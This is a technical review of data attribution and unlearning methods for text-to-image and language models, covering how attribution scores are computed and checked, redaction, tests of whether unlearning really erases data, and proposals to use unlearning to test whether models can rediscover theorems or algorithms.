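Unlearning changes a finished model to remove the effect of some of its data. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Sheng-Yu Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) use it to attribute a generated picture without unlearning every training image separately. They make the model forget the picture itself, then look for the training images that the model now reconstructs worse.

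The input is a finished model and a picture y that it generated. The update is

new weights = old weights + (α/n) F⁻¹ g_y,

where g_y is the gradient of the loss on the picture, α sets the size of the step and F, the Fisher information, approximates the curvature. The plus sign raises the loss on y instead of lowering it, while F⁻¹ limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data. Each training image z then gets the score

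score(z) = (loss on z after the update) − (loss on z before it).

For a small step, this score is about (α/n) g_zᵀ F⁻¹ g_y, which has the same form as the influence formula with the two gradients swapped. The swap doesn't change the value because the curvature matrix F is symmetric. One update can therefore replace separate updates for more than 100,000 training images, although the method still has to measure the loss on every image.

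When Wang and colleagues raised the loss on the picture without the protection from F, the method selected images that were no more influential than random ones. They also got better results by changing only the weights that connect the prompt to the picture.

### Estimating the effect of a whole group

For a group such as an artistic style, adding up scores for single images can miss their joint effect. GUDA, from Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, instead makes one copy of the full model for each group and uses unlearning to remove that group from its copy. The score for group k is

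score(k) = ELBO(picture, full model) − ELBO(picture, model after unlearning k),

where the ELBO is a lower limit on the log-probability that a diffusion model gives to a picture. A high score means that the picture became less probable once the group was gone.

GUDA unlearns the group by adding noise to the group's images and training the copy to remove it as if each image had started as a similar one from the remaining data. A second term in the loss keeps the copy's predictions for the remaining images close to those of the full model. Prompts complicate this, because a model trained without a style would not have seen descriptions of that style either. GUDA therefore keeps the content of the prompt, replaces the style description with that of a remaining style, and trains the copy to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the edited one.

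GUDA requires only that the unlearned copy behave enough like a retrained model to rank the groups in the same order. This may be possible even if unlearning does not fully erase a group.

### Two ways to check the scores

The linear datamodelling score measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets of the data. The experimenter draws the subsets, retrains the model on each and measures the output of interest. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured outputs.

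Suppose a method gives training images A, B, C and D scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The outputs here are invented:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A and C | 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

Two subsets are each one place away from their predicted rank. With m subsets and rank differences d, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A real test needs many more models. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each to average out the effect of the seed.

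Only the order matters in this test, so multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result. The test also assumes that effects add up, which is why Wang and colleagues declined to use it for their method. It can penalise a method that correctly estimates the effects of single removals. In the example where either A or B is enough, the exact leave-one-out effects are both zero, so the method predicts the same output for every subset and cannot rank them. The datamodel's weights of 1/2 would separate the subsets that contain neither image from those that contain at least one.

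The other test is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the output changes more than it does after deleting the same number of random examples. This measures the effect of removal directly, without assuming that the effects of individual examples add up. But it tests only the top of the ranking, and usually requires training a new model for every output and every method.

### Accuracy against running time

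Wang and colleagues ran this test with an image generator trained on MS-COCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. They generated 110 pictures and, for each one, deleted the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs and retrained the model. Repeating this for twelve ranking methods required almost 4,000 retrained models.

The same team extended the comparison in November 2025. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, improved the unlearning method with a better approximation of the curvature, related to K-FAC. They also trained a small network to predict its rankings from features of the images and captions. The loss figures below are for the generated picture, in thousandths:

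| Way of choosing photographs | Time per picture | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 deleted | Rise in loss, 4,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similar pixels | 0.6 seconds | 19 GB | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Similar content (DINO) | 0.01 seconds | 0.35 GB | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.3 hours | 0.4 GB | 5.6 | 9.8 |
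| Unlearning, 2025 version | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Network trained on unlearning scores | 0.02 seconds | 0.35 GB | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Deleting 4,000 random photographs raised the loss no more than deleting 500, so nearly all of that 3.5 must come from retraining itself, and a method's effect should be measured as the rise above it. With 500 photographs deleted, choosing them with the best unlearning method adds 2.3. Choosing them by similarity using DINO, a general-purpose network that represents what an image shows, adds 1.3. Similarity therefore achieves a little over half of the effect in roughly a 700,000th of the time. With 4,000 deleted, it does better than TRAK.

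The ranking of the methods depends on the measure, though. When Wang and colleagues regenerated the pictures from the same noise and compared pixels, deleting the training images chosen by D-TRAK caused larger changes than deleting those chosen by either version of unlearning.

The fast network learned from rankings that the slow method first had to produce for about 5,000 generated pictures. Once trained, it attributes a picture in less than the 21.5 seconds needed to generate one. The team also built a version for Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would have taken too much computation. They therefore checked only that the fast network agreed with the slow method, and the two could agree even if both chose the wrong photographs.

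### A method that fails when others run it

*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a different version of unlearning, called MUCS. MUCS raises the loss on the generated picture while continuing to train on the real data, and stops when the model predicts the picture about as badly as an untrained model would. It then measures the relative change in loss on each training image, using the same noise for all of them.

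Their deletion test covers 20 generated pictures at a time. They delete the top 2% of training images for each picture, up to 40% of the data in total, then retrain the model and generate the pictures again from the same noise. The score is the probability that a picture changes more after this deletion than after a random deletion of the same size, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They ran the test six times for each dataset.

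MUCS scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on ArtBench and 0.76 on MS-COCO. The 2024 unlearning method scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than chance, although it was the best method by most measures in its own paper. Murata and colleagues also got near-chance results when they used it to identify influential styles.

The difference may come from the implementation. Serrà and colleagues wrote their own version, tuned its settings on CIFAR-10 and used a different kind of network. They suggest that the method's settings are hard to get right. Noise is another likely reason, since the loss of a diffusion model varies a lot with the noise added to an image. When they measured each loss in MUCS with different noise, the results of MUCS fell by 19%, the largest drop from any change they tried. Both unfavourable comparisons came from Sony, so a test by an independent group would help settle this.

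Deleting 20 lists together also weakens the test. A picture may change because of photographs chosen for the other 19. A method that always picked generally important images could also score well without identifying which images influenced a particular picture, though Serrà and colleagues found little overlap between the lists, which makes this less likely. A direct check would be to generate extra pictures for which no images had been deleted and see whether they change less.

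### A better ranking from a less exact formula

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Shixuan Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same test to two new methods. TID uses gradients to estimate how much removing a training image would change the network's denoising of the generated picture, rather than the network's loss. TIDE is a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's internal values.

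| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS, another gradient method | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TIDE takes milliseconds per picture, while TID and MUCS have to go through the training data again for each picture. Similarity does poorly on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench but is competitive on MS-COCO, where DINO is within the margin of error of MUCS. Adding similarity scores to MUCS raised its earlier MS-COCO result from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered its CIFAR-10 result from 0.90 to 0.71. No method is clearly best, and anyone with a new dataset would need to run a deletion test before choosing one.

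Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their formula mattered. Two factors that the exact derivation requires changed the results by less than 1%, and using only the direction of each gradient improved them. So the best version of TID ranks images well but estimates the size of each effect poorly. It also squares its result, which removes the sign, so a high score could mean that a training image made the generated picture either more or less likely.

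### Comparing groups with retrained models

GUDA's test is stricter in one respect, because it compares the method's results with those of models retrained without each group. Murata and colleagues ran it on 2,048 generated pictures, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the groups. GUDA's choice of most influential class matched that of the retrained models for 72.7% of the pictures, compared with 71.6% for DAS, 66.2% for CLIP similarity and 11.8% for TRAK. Guessing would give 10%. GUDA took about two hours and retraining took 208, while CLIP similarity took less than a minute.

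The gain over similarity is modest, perhaps because the most influential class is often obvious. A generated horse probably depends most on photographs of horses, and any good image classifier could identify that class. All the methods did badly at ranking the classes below the top one. GUDA's ranking of all ten classes had an average correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from retraining.

The second test used 16 artistic styles, where the answer is less obvious. GUDA's top style matched that of the retrained models for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and 4.7% for the 2024 unlearning method. The unlearning method also took 158 hours, more than three times as long as training all the comparison models, because it unlearns each picture separately. With few groups and many pictures, retraining can be faster than unlearning each picture.

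The comparison models for styles started from Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on a vast number of images, probably including many in those styles, so they measure only the effect of leaving a style out of the last stage of training. Chance differences between runs also limit how much agreement any method could reach, as they did when Briq and colleagues left out one cluster at a time.

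### Labels in place of retraining

A picture can depend on some training images for its shapes and on others for its colours. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. D-TRAK's top-ranked images nearly always had the right colour, but only 1% of its top ten had the right shape. The paper's method, CADT, ranks images separately for each feature. It compares the network's internal values under two prompts that differ only in that feature, and follows the difference through the denoising steps. Over 90% of the top ten images had the right shape in CADT's shape ranking, and over 90% had the right colour in its colour ranking.

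This is useful evidence that a single ranking can leave out half of the answer. But the paper's main results are based on how many top-ranked images have the right label, and involve no retraining. A program that looked up the labels would get a perfect score without any information about influence.

### Influence estimates for language models

Influence functions are practical for far larger language models than retraining is. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues calculated them for models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation related to K-FAC. Nobody can retrain models of that size often enough to check the estimates, so the evidence that they work comes from smaller models, such as those in the grammar experiment by William Dai and colleagues.

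*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to parts of the model, called attention heads, instead of its output. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns: if "Marie" was followed by "Curie" earlier in a text, they make "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". The study used influence functions to find the training examples that contributed most to induction heads in the Pythia models, then deleted the highest-ranked of these, a small fraction of the data, and trained again. This changed how the heads developed, while random deletions had no such effect. Highly repetitive text, such as the code behind web pages and scientific documents, was especially influential.

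Here m in the influence formula measures the presence of a mechanism rather than the probability of a word. This measurement can reveal an effect that isn't visible in the output, since a model may have several ways to produce the same word. However, the deletions removed many examples at once, as in the grammar experiment.

### Why the scores of a group do not add up

Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores. This sum can be wrong even for the model with one weight, which meets every assumption behind influence functions. According to the formula, removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 should change the mean by −1.5, and removing the 3 should change it by +0.25, for a total of −1.25. Removing both actually lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, so the estimate is half the true effect. Adding the exact leave-one-out results also gives the wrong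 answer, about −1.67.

The error grows with the share of the data removed. The formula assumes that the remaining examples together constrain the weights as strongly as the full dataset did, but each removal weakens that constraint. Redundancy also increases the error, as it did with images A and B.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that the estimated effects of different groups correlated well with the true effects, even where the estimates were far off in size. Murata and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that adding up scores often fails to capture group effects. Both readings are reasonable, since a method can rank groups nearly correctly and still be wrong about how much each one matters. In a second paper, from 2020, Basu and colleagues try to correct the size of the estimates by adding terms for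 the interactions between examples.

### Five hundred photographs and one

A successful deletion test gives evidence about the deleted examples as a group, which is easy to misread as evidence about single examples. In the MS-COCO test, deleting the best 500 photographs raised the loss on a picture by 2.3 thousandths more than deleting random ones. If all 500 contributed equally and their effects added up, each would have raised the loss by about 0.005 thousandths. Retraining alone changed the loss by 3.5 thousandths, more than 700 times as much. The test shows that the picture depended on something in the 500 photographs, but it could not have detected the effect of a typical one.

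These results do not conflict with attribution decay, because a generated picture can stay much the same when any single photograph is removed from the training data and still change when 500 related ones are removed together.

Different methods also choose very different images. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked lists from the methods they tested and found that almost no two lists shared more than 35% of their images. Yet several of these methods did clearly better than random deletion on the same datasets. If deleting the images on either of two lists with little in common can change a picture, an image's place on one list is weak evidence that the picture depended on it. To show that the picture depended on a particular photograph, an experimenter would have to delete that photograph alone and retrain over enough seeds to distinguish its effect from chance, and the estimates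 were meant to avoid that retraining.

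## Erasing data from a finished model

Unlearning can be used to remove data as well as to rank training images, usually through brief extra training. If this worked reliably, researchers could run any number of removal experiments starting from one good model. In practice, edited models often stop producing an output even though their weights still hold most of what is needed to produce it.

### Raising the loss on some data and not on the rest

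Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning, changes the weights so that the loss on the examples to forget rises. On its own this can ruin the model, so most methods also hold down the loss on other data. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write the combination as

total loss = (forgetting loss) + λ × (loss on the data to keep),

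where the forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse at the data to forget, and λ sets the balance between the two.

This method can leave a model further from the forgotten example than a model that never saw it. The model with one weight, trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, has a weight of 4, and retraining it without the 10 gives 2. Gradient ascent on the 10 pushes the weight down from 4, past 2 and on without limit, because the loss on the 10 keeps rising. Adding the average loss on 1, 2 and 3, multiplied by λ, stops the weight at 0 when λ = 5 and at 1 when λ = 9. The weight approaches 2 only as λ becomes very large.

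Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe several alternatives. Negative preference optimisation treats the text to forget as a bad answer and makes it less likely, while keeping the model close to the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on that text, records how its weights change, and moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal values in random directions whenever the model reads the unwanted text. The researchers attribute much of the damage from unlearning to penalties on every token of a text, including common words the model needs elsewhere.

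### Redaction

Redaction aims to stop a model from producing certain outputs, whether or not a retrained model would still produce them. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, redacted images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. These train two networks together: one learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the other learns to generate images that the first classifies as real. To redact a kind of image, they continued training both networks but labelled the unwanted images as fake, so the generating network learned not to produce them. On CIFAR-10, the share of generated images that a classifier labelled as airplanes fell from 13% to about 0.8%. This took 30 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the original training.

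Retraining was less effective for this purpose. When Kong and Chaudhuri deleted the images related to a class and trained again, up to 10% of the new model's pictures still appeared to belong to that class. They explain the difference with a model that fits a bell curve to numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 13% of the curve lies below -1.5 or above 1.5. If the experimenter deletes every number outside that range and fits a new curve, about 4% of the new curve still lies outside it (given plenty of data), because a bell curve always has tails. Redaction would reduce that share to zero. A redacted model therefore differs from the counterfactual model by design, and we cannot infer from the absence of an output what the training data had contributed.

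Kong and Chaudhuri also used redaction to study the training data. They measured how easy each unwanted image was to redact by how far the second network's rating of its realism fell, and found that images with high initial ratings were the easiest. This result is partly due to the scoring method. If redaction lowered every rating to the same value, the highest initial ratings would fall furthest, whatever the model had learned from those images.

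Their follow-up, *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (2023), retrained only the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt, so that it treated a prompt for a blue bird as a prompt for a red one. This took about half an hour on one graphics processor, while training the whole model took more than a day. The rest of the network did not change, so it kept anything it had learned about drawing blue birds. Altered prompts still produced a picture that fitted the original description better than the replacement in 36% to 66% of attempts, depending on the redacted phrase.

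Diffusion models have since largely replaced these generators, and erasure methods have changed with them. Kong and Chaudhuri describe early methods for Stable Diffusion that train the model to avoid a style, or edit the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture. Later methods prune the network by setting to zero the few weights that seem responsible for a memorised image. For language models, some recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward answers that leave out the subject to be forgotten.

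### Comparing the edited model with a retrained one

To be useful in a removal experiment, an edited model has to behave like the counterfactual model. If U is the unlearning procedure, the requirement is

m(U(A(D, r), s)) ≈ m(A(D∖s, r′)),

for every measurement m that matters to the experiment. The two sides should differ by no more than two counterfactual models with different seeds would. Researchers usually compare accuracy on the forgotten examples, accuracy on the remaining ones, and the success of a membership inference attack. The obvious difficulty is that this comparison needs a retrained model, which unlearning was meant to make unnecessary.

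Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that does without one. They argue that training on a set of images leaves the network's responses to those images statistically dependent on one another. To look for this dependence, they:

1. split the forgotten images at random into two halves and record the network's internal values for each image;
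2. measure the dependence between the halves with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero for independent quantities, and repeat this for 200 random pairings;
3. do the same for images that they know were in the training data and for images that they know were not.

The unlearning passes if the results for the forgotten set are closer to those for images the model never saw.

The main experiments used image classifiers. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, either by retraining or with one of four unlearning methods, and tested sets of 1,000 forgotten images:

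| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Success of membership attack | Forgotten sets that appeared unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

The membership attack had the same success rate for Unroll as for retraining, but by the new test, Unroll had removed almost nothing. Random labels, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images, came closest to retraining. The resulting model still classified 98.6% of those images correctly, about five percentage points more than a model that had never trained on them. It passed the independence test while keeping much of the benefit of the data, so passing one test is not enough to show that the data has been erased.

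The test may also be detecting a difference in how widely the network's responses spread within each of the two halves. Pairing the halves at random destroys any link between particular images, and the average over all such pairings depends only on that spread. The test could still be a useful detector, but passing it would not establish independence in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has simply deteriorated might pass too. The test also needs hundreds of images, so it cannot check the removal of a single fact.

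### Answers that returned under a different prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested whether forgotten answers were really gone from language models. They used six unlearning methods to make three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters forget BBC news, the Harry Potter books or text related to biosecurity. When asked what pay rise nurses in Scotland had accepted, one model answered 6.5% before unlearning and 7% afterwards, so by the usual measure it had forgotten the answer.

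They then reworded the prompts without changing the edited models' weights. Averaged over the six methods, this recovered 51% of the supposedly forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about Harry Potter. For the biosecurity questions, the rate was between 40% and 65% with five of the methods.

Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses, because the researchers tried several wordings for each question and the biosecurity test was multiple choice. An experimenter could measure how often guessing succeeds by giving the same prompts to a model that had never trained on the material. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the recovered news answers, because those questions were not multiple choice.

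The study also measured which words in a question had the most influence on the answer. These words stayed much the same for 70% of the news questions that the models still answered correctly after unlearning, and for 35% of those they now got wrong. Unlearning therefore seems to have worked partly by changing how the models respond to a question, without removing the answer.

### Memorised images that survived pruning

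Pruning sets the responsible weights to zero, so it looks more final than retraining. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised. They first used the original prompts, then searched for other numerical inputs that might produce the same image. An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it.

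| Images and model | Reproduced from the original prompt | Reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, before pruning | 98% | not applicable |
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, before pruning | 0% | 0% |

The last row is essential because a long enough search can make a generator produce almost any image. Kowalczuk and colleagues limited the search so that it recovered memorised images but hardly ever produced others. In a further check, its success rate for images the model had not memorised was 2%. They estimate that reliably producing an arbitrary image would take more than ten times as much searching.

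They also found little sign that each image had its own place in the network. The inputs that produced an image were scattered, different inputs for the same image led to different internal values, and the two pruning methods chose inconsistent sets of weights. Fine-tuning the whole network against the inputs that still produced the images removed them more reliably. The results come from one old model, because no other has a comparable public list of memorised prompts.

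### A blocked output does not locate the knowledge

If a prompt stops producing a memorised image after some of the model's weights are pruned, the experimenter cannot tell from this alone whether those weights held the image or only connected it to that prompt. If they only connected it, the model still holds the image, and other prompts that lead to it can still produce it.

Zhao and colleagues provide an even clearer case, because they changed no weights and so cannot have removed the knowledge from them. They had language models write programs for problems that call for well-known algorithms, and prevented the models from generating the algorithms' names. One problem called for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting links with the smallest possible total capacity. Success fell from 70% to zero for one model and from 93% to zero for another. Blocking the names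 also blocked some tokens that the models use in ordinary reasoning, and general programming scores fell by a few points.

If an answer comes back after light retraining, that does not prove the model had kept it either, because the model may have learned it again from the new data. Only comparison with a counterfactual model given the same retraining can distinguish the two possibilities. O'Brien and colleagues made nearly this comparison with their filtered models, which resisted retraining for far longer than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed.

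### Erasing a theorem

An answer could also return because the model worked it out. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes using this as a test of scientific discovery. The experimenter erases a known result and everything that directly supports it, which Yang calls the forget-closure, and then asks the model to derive the result.

One example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof multiplies together any finite list of primes and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors are not on the list. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

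The forget-closure would include:

- the theorem and its paraphrases, such as "there is no largest prime";
- Euclid's proof and all the other known proofs;
- the supporting lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor;
- stronger results that imply the theorem, such as the existence of a prime between any number above 1 and its double;
- scattered statements that would together give the theorem away.

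Once the model has unlearned all this, the experimenter checks whether any of it remains by asking about the theorem in different ways, examining the network's internal values and seeing whether a little retraining brings the theorem back. The experimenter then gives the model the definitions, axioms and rules of inference and asks it to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A valid proof would be evidence that the model can construct knowledge as well as recall it.

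The hardest part is deciding where the closure ends. Taken literally, it includes the axioms, since the theorem follows from them. Yang exempts the axioms, but the experimenter still has to choose which results between them and the theorem to erase. Keeping the lemma about prime factors leaves the model only one clever step to find, while erasing everything about factors may leave it unable to work with primes at all.

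Current methods may not be able to erase such a closure. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark for unlearning scientific claims in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* and found that existing methods often suppress the claims only superficially. They note that scientific claims are harder to remove than isolated examples because they are interconnected.

### What success or failure could mean

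Yang argues that success would show constructive ability, while failure would show that the model depends on stored fragments. Both conclusions need further controls. The model might succeed because some of Euclid's proof survived unlearning, and Lean would accept a remembered proof as readily as a new one. It might fail because unlearning had damaged its algebra or its ability to use Lean, or had made it less likely to discuss primes. Yang proposes checking general ability on unrelated tests, but these could easily miss damage confined to number theory.

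| Control | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch without the closure and set it the same task | Any difference between the edited and counterfactual models |
| Ask the edited model to prove other theorems about primes | Damage to closely related skills |
| Explain the proof in words and ask for it in Lean | Damage to the skill of writing proofs |
| Erase an unrelated theorem in the same way, then ask for Euclid's | General damage from the unlearning procedure |

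If the edited model failed to find Euclid's proof, the failure would be informative only if the model could still prove similar theorems and could write out the proof after an explanation. Success would be harder to confirm, because no set of questions can rule out every remnant of the erased material. A model trained from scratch without the closure, or only on text from before a discovery, would have no erased material to recover, though the filter might have missed some text that should have been excluded.

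### Twenty algorithms

Nobody seems to have published a version of the test with theorems, but Zhao and colleagues ran one in 2026 with 20 computer algorithms. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made a separate edited copy for each algorithm. During unlearning, a copy received a reward for readable answers that another language model judged to reveal nothing about the algorithm. The copy then had to write a program for a problem that required the algorithm, and the program had to give correct results within a time limit.

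Without hints, the average success rate fell from 81% to 30% for one model, from 80% to 35% for another and from 38% to 7% for the third. For nine of the 20 algorithms, no edited model succeeded in any of its 128 attempts. The researchers also gave step-by-step instructions in some trials, which helps to separate missing ideas from missing skills. These are the results for five of the nine algorithms with one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

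| Algorithm | No hint, before | No hint, after | Full instructions, before | Full instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's voting algorithm | 96% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler | 77% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | 100% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Manacher's | 95% | 0% | 99% | 31% |
| Hierholzer's | 42% | 0% | 50% | 5% |

Moore's voting algorithm finds the majority item in a list with a single counter. The edited model could program it perfectly when told how, so it probably failed without hints because it didn't find the idea. Hierholzer's algorithm finds a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once. The edited model usually failed to program it even with full instructions, so its failure to reinvent the algorithm is weak evidence about its inventiveness. The results for Knuth–Morris–Pratt, a fast text-search algorithm and one of Yang's own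 suggestions for the test, fall between these two.

Unlearning also lowered scores on general tests. The largest of the three models, Gemma-4-12B, scored 82% on a mathematics competition before unlearning and an average of 68% afterwards. The copy that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform scored 46%.

Some successes are equally doubtful. After Gemma had supposedly unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes, about 26% of its answers to test questions still showed some knowledge of it. Gemma solved the programming task in 88% of attempts, up from 52% before unlearning, and forgetting the algorithm cannot explain that improvement. The unlearning also targeted only questions about the algorithm itself and did not attempt to remove the whole closure.

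Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent an algorithm, because any leftover knowledge would raise it. But damaged skills or a learned tendency to avoid the algorithm would lower it. The reward encouraged that avoidance, much as gradient ascent pushed the single weight past 2. The researchers tried to limit this by keeping programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and the results with full instructions suggest that it worked for some algorithms.

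They also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so chance may explain some of the differences. They had no model retrained without the target algorithm for comparison, and they suggest training one as future work. Training a small one would be affordable, but it might be too weak to invent the algorithm even if the training went as planned.
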